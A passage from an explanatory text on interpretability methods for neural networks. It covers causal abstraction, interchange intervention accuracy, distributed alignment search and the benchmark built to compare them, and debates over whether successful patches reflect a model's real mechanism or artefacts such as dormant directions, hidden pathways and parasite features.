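They ran 256 combinations of replacement outputs for each pair of heads and prompt. In the median run, the Name Mover's effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size (taking the root mean square over the combinations). The largest change from a single combination in each run had a median of 17.4%. They then preregistered a test on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. In all eight, the change stayed below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effects. That range is about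 6.5 times the typical effect, so the 1% limit allows changes of up to about 6.5% of the typical effect.

Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory. They had planned to compare these heads with four that have no known role in the task, but most of the changes for those four were too close to the computer's rounding error to measure reliably. The four are also in much earlier layers, so even a clear difference might have been due to their depth rather than their role. Two other hypotheses they registered in advance failed, including one that a circuit found with one kind of patching would lose accuracy under another.

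The test's most important limit is that it forces the Name Mover's output. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend, and therefore what they output. Forcing the output blocks that route. The test therefore shows that the rest of the network combines the two heads' outputs almost by simple addition, but not that the heads work independently. This result is compatible with the large interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for one of the same Name Movers, because they changed the whole prompt, and with it many heads, while Kadu and colleagues changed one other head.

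## Testing whether a network carries out a stated algorithm

Patching measures how much a component affects an answer, but a researcher could measure every effect in a circuit without knowing what its parts compute. In causal abstraction, the researcher first writes down an algorithm and pairs each of its variables with a part of the network, then checks whether matching changes to a variable and its paired part lead the algorithm and the network to the same answer.

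Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Perhaps it adds x and y, and then adds z to the result. The test of this idea has three steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one. Here the rules are S = x + y and output = S + z.
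2. Pair S with some group of activations in the network.
3. Intervene on both and compare. On the input (1, 2, 3), give S the value it has on (4, 5, 6), which is 9. The algorithm now outputs 9 + 3 = 12. Then run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the chosen activations with those from its run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network also outputs 12.

An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it takes on another input. The input that supplies the value is the source, and the input that receives it is the base. In the network this is activation patching, but now the algorithm predicts an exact result. Here it predicts 12, which differs from both the base's answer (6) and the source's (15), so a network that only switched from one finished answer to the other would fail the test.

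A probe might also find the source's z in the chosen activations, but an output of 12 shows that the network didn't use it.

### The condition for a match

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this idea to say what it takes for a brain or a neural network to carry out a computation. Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. The condition is

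τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, and Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. The function τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. A researcher can either intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm under it. Both procedures must give the same values for every intervention that ω can translate.

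If the condition holds, the algorithm gives correct answers to Woodward's what-if questions about the network, including questions about its internal steps.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the condition with a task that psychologists have used to test abstract reasoning in animals and children. The input consists of two pairs, and the question is whether they agree in being equal or unequal. With inputs of 0 and 1, the answer to (0, 0, 1, 1) is yes because both pairs are equal. The answer to (0, 1, 1, 0) is also yes because both are unequal. For (0, 0, 1, 0) it is no. An obvious algorithm is

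B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

The network has two hidden layers, h and k, and an output y. ReLU is the function that turns negative values into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

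An output of zero means yes. The sum h₁ + h₂ is the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂, and h₃ + h₄ is the size of the difference for the other pair. If the inputs were only 0 and 1, k₁ + k₂ alone would give the answer. The terms with −0.99 are needed for other numbers. If the numbers in one pair differ by 1 and those in the other differ by 3, both pairs are unequal and the answer should be yes, but k₁ + k₂ is 2, which would mean no. Subtracting 0.99 × (1 + 3) makes the total negative, so y is zero.

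We can now pair the algorithm's variables with the network's. B₁ goes with h₁ and h₂, and it is 1 when they are equal, which happens only when both are zero. B₂ likewise goes with h₃ and h₄, C is 1 when y is zero, and the k layer has no counterpart. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) shows that any such pairing breaks down into three operations: ignoring some variables (the k layer), merging others (h₁ with h₂), and treating different values as the same (h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and h₁ = 0, h₂ = 1 both mean "unequal").

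Take (0, 0, 1, 0) as the base, and copy in h₁ and h₂ from the source (1, 0, 0, 0):

| | Base | Source | Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂ | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| h₃, h₄ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| y | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | ReLU(−1.98) = 0 |
| Network's answer | No | No | Yes |
| B₁, B₂ in the algorithm | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
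| Algorithm's answer | No | No | Yes |

The network answers no to both inputs, but the swap makes it answer yes, as the algorithm predicts. The network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction for all 256 combinations of base and source. The later layers use h₁ and h₂ only through their sum, which is 0 when B₁ is 1 and 1 when B₁ is 0.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues also built a larger network for pairs of shapes, with 81 possible inputs. They report that the network matches the algorithm on all 531,441 (81³) combinations of a base and two sources, with B₁ taken from one source and B₂ from the other.

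### Why a lookup table fails

A program that looks up answers in a 16-cell table would give the same answers as the small network. Suppose it reads the four digits as a single cell number and prints that cell's contents. The cell number is then the only intermediate value, so replacing the base's cell number with the source's makes the program print the source's answer. In the example above, that answer is no, but the algorithm predicts yes.

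The cell number therefore can't stand in for B₁. It gives the predicted answer only when B₂ is the same for base and source, which happens in half of all combinations. It fails as B₂ for the same reason. The contents of the cell match C, but so does the output of any system that answers correctly.

A lookup table of 16 stored answers can pass the test for B₁ if it is laid out differently, with a row for each possible first pair and a column for each possible second pair. Replacing the base's row number with the source's selects the cell for the source's first pair and the base's second pair, which contains the answer the algorithm predicts. But the row number only identifies the first pair, and the program never computes whether that pair's members are equal. To distinguish this program from one that does, a researcher has to examine what the variable that passed encodes.

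### Scoring an imperfect match

Trained networks rarely meet the condition exactly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = interventions after which the network gives the algorithm's answer / interventions tried

If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy. On a yes-or-no task, a useless pairing can score about 50% by chance, as the cell number does.

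IIA is a weaker test than the full condition because it compares only the final outputs. It is also an average, so a few serious failures barely affect it. In 2019, Sander Beckers and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, the largest disagreement between the two systems.

Interchange interventions have the advantage of copying in activations that the network produces on real inputs. This partly meets the matching condition of Craver and colleagues, although the copied activations may still form an unusual combination with the rest of the base run.

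### Variables spread across neurons

Early studies tried candidate pairings one at a time. Geiger and colleagues did this in 2021 for two networks that classify how two sentences are related, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. On a difficult test set, a version of BERT scored 88% and partly matched a logical algorithm for the task. A simpler network scored 46% and showed no sign of the algorithm.

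This kind of search assumes that each variable has its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example where that assumption fails. Their network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if both are 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, where a positive number means yes

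The network gets all four inputs right and keeps x₁ and x₂ until the last step, but each neuron contains some of both. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, an algorithm that copies x₁ from the source should answer yes. But if we pair x₁ with h₁, the patched network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and answers no.

The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°, so 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°. Rotating it back gives coordinates r₁ and r₂, which equal x₁ and x₂. The base is then (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), so copying r₁ gives (1, 1). Rotating this by 20° again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The output is 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, so the answer is yes.

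### Distributed alignment search

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the 2023 paper introduced, learns it:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates to give each variable in the algorithm.
2. Start with a random rotation, R.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both lists of activations.
4. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
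5. Apply the inverse rotation, and let the network finish its run with the result.
6. Compare its output with the algorithm's answer after the matching swap, and adjust R to make the two agree more closely.
7. Repeat with many bases and sources.

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. If h_b and h_s are the activations from the base and the source, the network continues with

h′ = R⁻¹[(I − P)Rh_b + PRh_s]

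where P keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and I − P does the opposite. Training looks for the R that minimises the total, over all the pairs of inputs, of

Loss(network's output with h′, algorithm's output after the swap)

The loss is large when the network gives a low probability to the answer the algorithm predicts. R is an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses activations so that some coordinates can match an algorithm's variables.

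Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the task of comparing two pairs, using random lists of numbers as the objects. It solved the task perfectly, even for new objects. They then tested three hypotheses about its internal variables:

| What the variables record | Best IIA with DAS | Best IIA with whole neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 100% | 73% |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 99% | 64% |
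| Which object comes first | 55% | 54% |

A search restricted to whole neurons would have missed the algorithm. The failure of the last hypothesis shows that DAS could not make just any variable fit this network. But the scores are probably somewhat inflated, because they are the best of several settings and three training runs each, measured on the same data used to learn the rotation.

Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to networks with random weights, which performed the task no better than chance. For small networks, DAS couldn't raise IIA at all, and they take this as evidence that it can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. However, DAS could raise IIA when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, so very wide layers still need a random-network baseline, as probes do.

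### Looking inside a variable that passes

The row-and-column table passed because its row number identified the whole first pair. Geiger and colleagues tested whether the network passed for the same reason. They learned a second rotation within the coordinates that matched "the first pair is equal" and looked for a part that recorded the identity of the first object. The best IIA was 51%, no better than chance. The network had apparently retained the relation between the two objects but not their identities.

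The result was different for a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car, because every taxi is a car. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the implication. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain "not" and another for whether one word implies the other. DAS matched both variables to the network's representations with an IIA of 100%.

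The coordinates for "one word implies the other" had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, but that score did not reveal whether BERT was storing the relation or just the two words. The coordinates split almost perfectly into smaller parts that recorded the words themselves, with an IIA of up to 98%. So at that layer BERT was storing "taxi" and "car", not the relation between them. The test doesn't show whether later layers work out the relation or look it up.

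### DAS in larger language models

In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied DAS to Alpaca, a language model, as it decided whether a price lay between two numbers. Jing Huang and colleagues later found that locating an algorithm's variables helps predict how a model will do on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues account for this by saying, roughly, that the model succeeds when it matches the new input to an algorithm it already uses. If so, the located variables are part of something more general than memorised answers to familiar questions.

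The same paper warns that a variable might exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it. A more flexible search makes this more likely, so a high IIA on the original prompts doesn't replace a test on new ones.

### A benchmark for the methods

For years, researchers tested each new method with their own tasks and measures, which made methods hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides fixed tasks, models and pairs of inputs. Its tasks include the John and Mary sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

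One of its two tracks compares methods for finding circuits. For each method, the researchers build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They score each circuit by

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference between two answers and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that behaves like the full model has an f of 1. One of the benchmark's two measures is the average distance of f from 1 across the sizes, so lower is better. On the John and Mary sentences in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75 and several methods scored about 0.03.

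The best method overall was a version of attribution patching that estimates each effect in several steps. Surprisingly, it often beat exact patching of each connection, which scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5. Exact patching may have done worse partly because Mueller and colleagues ran this slower method on fewer examples, and possibly also because it tests connections one at a time, the limitation that Kadu and colleagues later analysed.

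The other track concerns single variables in an algorithm. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that a model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. This predicts different answers depending on which variable is swapped. Suppose the base has options A to D and the fourth is right, while the source has options P to S and the second is right. If the swap moves the position, the model should answer B, the letter of the second option in the base. If it moves the letter, the model should answer Q.

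Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list the benchmark's scores for Llama-3.1-8B on the colour questions. These are the IIA in the best layer, with the average over layers in brackets:

| What the researchers swap | Position of the right option | Letter of the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates learned by DAS | 91% (77%) | 100% (94%) |
| Selected neurons | 73% (66%) | 100% (86%) |
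| Selected sparse autoencoder latents | 65% (58%) | 99% (80%) |
| All activations at that place | 68% (46%) | 100% (77%) |

DAS performed best overall in the benchmark, and latents from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. DAS has an advantage because it can build new coordinates for the variable, while the methods in the next two rows only choose among existing ones. The gap also depends on the task. On the easier science questions, DAS located the position in Llama with an IIA of 84% in the best layer, compared with 82% for selected neurons. No method did nearly as well on the carry in two-digit addition.

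A high score here supports only what the hypothesis states. The algorithm for multiple-choice questions doesn't specify how the model finds the right option. Mueller and colleagues describe that step in their causal model as a lookup table from questions to positions. They also left out questions that the model got wrong, so the scores provide little information about its mistakes.

Arad and colleagues then ran an open competition on the benchmark. One team added non-linear functions to DAS, which let it bend the space of activations as well as rotate it. On a task about which country a city is in, the best IIA for Llama rose from 64% to 79%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible maps may find variables that the model doesn't have, and Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm to almost any network. The 15-point gain may therefore come from the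 map's flexibility rather than from variables in the model.

### Which interventions the score covers

The 16-cell table shows how much IIA can depend on the choice of inputs. Its cell number scores 50% as a stand-in for B₁ when bases and sources are chosen at random. But it scores 100% if every source happens to have the same B₂ as its base, which makes the table seem to carry out the algorithm.

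Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, therefore treats IIA as an estimate, much like a poll. The researcher first states a population, which consists of a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions. The true score is the average over that whole population,

F = 1 − E[Z]

where Z is 1 if the two systems disagree on a randomly drawn test and 0 if they agree. An experiment samples some of the tests, so it should report a margin of error.

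Asiaee shows how much the population matters using a network that reads handwritten digits. The simplified model being tested is a smaller copy that keeps 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each test draws two images and copies some of the kept neurons' activations from one run to the other, in both networks, then checks whether they name the same digit. A number p sets the chance that any given neuron takes part in the swap:

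| Which neurons the copy keeps | Score at p = 0.1 | Score at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Those whose activations vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| A random half | 95.4% | 52.1% |

The same copy scores 99% or 69% for faithfulness, depending on how many neurons the test swaps. A random half of the neurons scores 95% under mild swaps, so such a score is weak evidence that the parts that matter have been found.

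With a fixed number of tests, the margin of error is easy to calculate. For a margin of ε with 95% confidence, a standard bound requires

n ≥ ln(40) / (2ε²)

tests, or 738 for a margin of five percentage points. The bound no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that remain valid however often someone checks them. One version adjusts to how much the results vary. It needed 64 tests to establish that the better copy scores at least 90% at p = 0.1, while a simpler version needed 1,141.

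Researchers may also want to run more tests on interventions they expect to fail. Asiaee allows this by weighting the results. If a type of intervention makes up 1% of the population but 4% of the tests, each of its results gets a weight of one quarter. The score still describes the original population, and the researcher finds failures sooner.

None of this shows whether the score measures the right thing, and Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score from identifying the causal structure behind it. The paper's own results for GPT-2 small illustrate the difference. Restoring just three Name Mover heads recovered 96.4% of the model's behaviour on the John and Mary sentences, and restoring thirteen heads recovered 97.2%, with margins of only about half a percentage point. But as in the "Nobel Peace" example, the restored outputs already depend on earlier heads.

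## Interventions that give the right answer by the wrong route

A swap can also produce the predicted answer through a route that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. For example, the column program keeps a log of carries that nothing else in the program reads. Suppose a researcher's editing tool links this log to the tens column, so that changing "carry" to "no carry" in the log also subtracts one from the tens. The answers then change exactly as they would if the program read its carries from the log, even though the link exists only in the tool. Researchers who patch a single direction in a network's activations can create this kind of link without noticing.

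### A direction made of two unrelated parts

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda explain how an intervention can give the right answer by the wrong route. Suppose part of a network outputs two numbers, a and b. The first is 1 for one kind of prompt and −1 for another, but no later part uses it. The second is 0 for every ordinary prompt, but later parts do use it, and a negative value would flip the answer. Patching a alone has no effect because nothing uses it, and patching b alone has no effect because it is 0 in both runs.

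Now draw this on graph paper, with a running across and b running up. The base is at (1, 0) and the source is at (−1, 0). A patch along the diagonal gives the base the source's value of a + b and leaves a − b alone:

| | a | b | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Patched base | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The patched point is at (0, −1), below the line where all ordinary prompts lie. The answer flips because b is now negative. The difference between the prompts came from a, which has no causal effect on the output, but the patch changed the answer through b, which is normally dormant.

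The same thing happens in a tiny network that copies its input, x. It computes h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, so x reaches the output only through h₃. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂, gives h = (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although h₃ is still 1.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find a direction that represents which name comes first in the John and Mary sentence, searching once in the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP plays almost no part in the known circuit. It compresses 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on its output. The table gives the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A share above 100%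 means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part. Patching the whole MLP, which copies everything it would normally pass on, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, the three patches roughly agree, which is what one would expect if the direction is part of the normal route. (There, "disconnected" means that the main Name Mover heads can't read it.)

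The MLP might contain two genuine signals that normally cancel out, and the patch might change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two parts of a model that communicate. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

Changing similar directions in GPT-2 XL made it output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and removing the disconnected part of those directions eliminated the effect. Makelov and colleagues also show that a common way of editing facts is roughly equivalent to changing one such direction. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them.

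### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the test to h₃ in the copying network, which both sides accept as the genuine route. That direction also has a disconnected part, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing this part changes the direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the new direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine route fails the test.

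The figure of 1.8 depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, which removes the loss in this network because h becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss worse. The diagonal patch also gives 5 after rescaling, because this network's output depends on only one direction and both patches reduce to it. So the test can't distinguish the genuine route from the dormant one here, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on up to 768 directions.

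Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from real models. The patch in GPT-2's MLP made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They object to measuring the logit difference because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the difference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of a circuit often contribute to one signal, so three parts with an effect of this size would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also point out that, in the experiments on facts, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair. Such a direction may only insert the source's answer.

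Both sides agree on the geometry and that directions like the one in the MLP are common. They disagree about whether such a direction reveals something about the network or is an artefact of the patch. Wu and colleagues point out that the copying network can equally be described as computing x − x + x, with the diagonal carrying one of the copies. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, but say that a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components.

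The whole-MLP patch seems to be strong enough evidence to reject the claim that GPT-2 normally uses layer 8's MLP to pass on the order of the names. It doesn't rely on the disputed test, and it had no effect in the predicted direction. The MLP direction also fails the matching condition of Craver and colleagues, since patching along it makes the MLP produce a signal that it doesn't produce on ordinary sentences.

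### Harmless and harmful departures

Most interventions produce some activations that the network would never produce on its own. Suppose the ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1, and a patch takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that enough swaps of this kind will leave any region except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also measured such departures, which they call divergence, in DAS, sparse autoencoders and patches that add the average difference between two classes.

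Divergence is harmless to many claims if the later layers ignore it. It can be harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is silent on ordinary inputs but affects the output once a patch turns it on. Grant and colleagues give an example with three neurons that read four activations:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

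The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. There are two kinds of input in each class. To turn B into A, the patch adds the difference between the class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

| Input | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first kind | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
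| B, second kind | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The patch succeeds for both kinds of B. For the second kind, it works through u₁, which some A inputs also use. For the first kind, it works only through u₃, which no ordinary input activates, so its success there is not evidence of how the network recognises A.

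A hidden pathway can also have effects that a test misses. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, to the example, along with a context signal that favours it. On ordinary inputs, a signal below 1 never produces C, but after the patch, a signal of 0.8 is enough. A researcher who tested the patch only with weaker signals would not see this change.

Whether divergence does harm depends on the claim. A route through u₃ is acceptable if the aim is only to control the output, but not if the aim is to explain it. Grant and colleagues reduced divergence by adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to ordinary ones with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. Hidden pathways may still remain when divergence is smaller, though, and the researchers had no general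 way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

### Planting a wrong route on purpose

Such a method is hard to find partly because nobody knows which successes in a real network are false. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting hidden pathways in four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The other was to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet".

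Each planted unit computes ReLU(u·x − b), where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a fixed direction, and b is larger than any value of u·x on the test prompts. For example, if u·x never exceeds 4, b might be 4.5. The unit then outputs 0 on every test prompt, but a patch that pushes u·x to 6 makes it output 1.5. Liu and Chen checked each successful intervention by switching the planted units off, and labelled the success false if the answer changed back.

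Three kinds of pathway push individual neurons outside their usual range. The first uses new neurons that are otherwise silent, the second uses one existing neuron, and the third uses 64 existing neurons. A fourth kind pushes 128 existing neurons but keeps each within its usual range, so only the combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen then compared ways to detect the false successes. The simplest measures how far the patched activations are from the nearest ordinary ones. Their own method uses ordinary runs that give the same answer to record the range of each neuron after the patched location. It then repeats the patched run with those neurons clamped to their ranges and measures how much of the preference for the answer disappears. A variant first moves each layer's activations towards those of similar ordinary runs, which can also remove unusual combinations of activations.

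The table shows how well each method ranks false successes above genuine ones. Each entry is the range of average scores across models and kinds of pathway, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | He/she, neurons out of range | He/she, neurons in range | Is/are, neurons out of range | Is/are, neurons in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest ordinary activation | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
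| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Moving towards ordinary runs, then clamping | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

On the he/she task, distance from ordinary activations did worse than chance at telling false successes from genuine ones in every model, because the false successes were closer to ordinary activations. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small, typical-looking changes alter the answer, while genuine successes often need larger changes. A patch can therefore look normal where the researcher makes it and still work by a wrong route.

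Clamping works well when the pathway drives single neurons out of range, but the test comes close to assuming that condition. Pathways that stay in range are harder to handle. On the he/she task, the variant reached 0.85 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.73 for Pythia-6.9B, but only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen.

### How often DAS takes the wrong route

DAS searches for a direction that produces the predicted answer, so it may use a planted pathway if that is easier. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with out-of-range pathways, and on the he/she task 81 to 100% of its successes ran mainly through them. The share was lower for "is" and "are", at under 8% in GPT-2 and 47 to 76% in Qwen. High interchange intervention accuracy on the he/she task would therefore have been almost no evidence about the model's own mechanism.

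They also barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. With out-of-range pathways in place, DAS still switched the model's answer between "he" and "she" in 8 to 26% of cases, mostly through those pathways. In GPT-2, nearly all of DAS's successes used the pathways when its choice of directions was unrestricted. Penalising unusual activity in later layers cut that share to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When the genuine directions were unavailable, however, most of the successes that remained under the penalty were false.

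These results don't show how often hidden pathways occur when no one has planted them. To find out, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to unmodified models. They counted a successful intervention as suspect if clamping reduced the model's preference for the answer by more than the size of a typical ordinary preference. For standard interventions, including DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen.

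The exception was restricted DAS in Qwen, where about 30% of successes on the is/are task were suspect (49 of 154 in one setting and 47 of 155 in another). All the suspect successes were at the final token and involved neurons that are active on ordinary inputs but that the patch had driven out of range. Liu and Chen call these only candidates, because later layers can react to clamping and make its effect look larger than it is. In Pythia-6.9B, none of 2,232 successes was suspect when Liu and Chen excluded only one component besides the usual DAS direction. The genuine signal in that model probably extends over more directions than the search excluded, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

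The low rates suggest that false successes that drive neurons out of range are rare. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of these, but at most 2.6% of false successes that kept neurons in range. Hidden pathways that keep neurons in range could therefore be common in unmodified models without this test detecting them.

### Parasite features

An intervention can work by the wrong route even without a dormant direction. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, but no other part of the model uses it. The model already has a direction that determines whether it writes "is" or "are". A patch along the diagonal between this direction and the neuron can make "The woman next to the counter" continue with "are". The model would then seem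 to use gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, which no competent model of English does.

Real models need no added neuron, since many properties are readable from activations without affecting a given answer. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, and prove that a linear alignment map can always create one under three conditions:

- One direction separates the inputs. All those with some property lie clearly on one side, and all those without it on the other.
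- Another direction steers the output. A large enough push one way produces one answer, and a large enough push the other way produces the other.
- The two groups are far enough apart, compared with the spread within each, for a single scaling factor to work. It must turn a difference between groups into a push that changes the answer, and a difference within a group into one too small to do so.

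For example, suppose one group lies between −5 and −4 on the first direction and the other between 4 and 5. On the second direction, all inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the output is sure to change above 10 or below −10. A map that doubles the difference between two inputs on the first direction and adds the result to the second will work. Inputs from different groups differ by at least 8, so the map shifts the second value by at least 16, which always takes it past 10 or −10. Inputs from the same group differ by at most 1, so the shift is at most 2 and never reaches either threshold.

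The conditions don't require the two directions to be related in the network. Ordinary DAS uses a rotation, which can't stretch differences in this way, but Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations when the groups are even further apart. So restricting DAS to rotations makes parasite features harder to create but doesn't rule them out.

### A carry that the model may not use

Nobody would propose that gender determines a verb's number, so that example misleads no one. A carry in addition is different, because it is a plausible part of how a model adds. Sutter and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on the hypothesis that it adds column by column, with a separate variable for the carry. Take 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source:

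| | Units | Carry | Tens | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 27 + 64 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 1 | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 | 91 |
| Source, 18 + 11 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 29 |
| Base with the source's carry | 7 + 4 = 11 | 0 | 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 | 81 |

If the patch moves only the carry, the model should answer 81. DAS with a rotation couldn't produce the predicted answers consistently. Sutter and colleagues then used a slightly more flexible map that rotates the activations and stretches two of the resulting coordinates. In layer 20, patching one of these coordinates gave the predicted answers on nearly all new sums. By the usual standard of causal abstraction, this counts as finding the carry.

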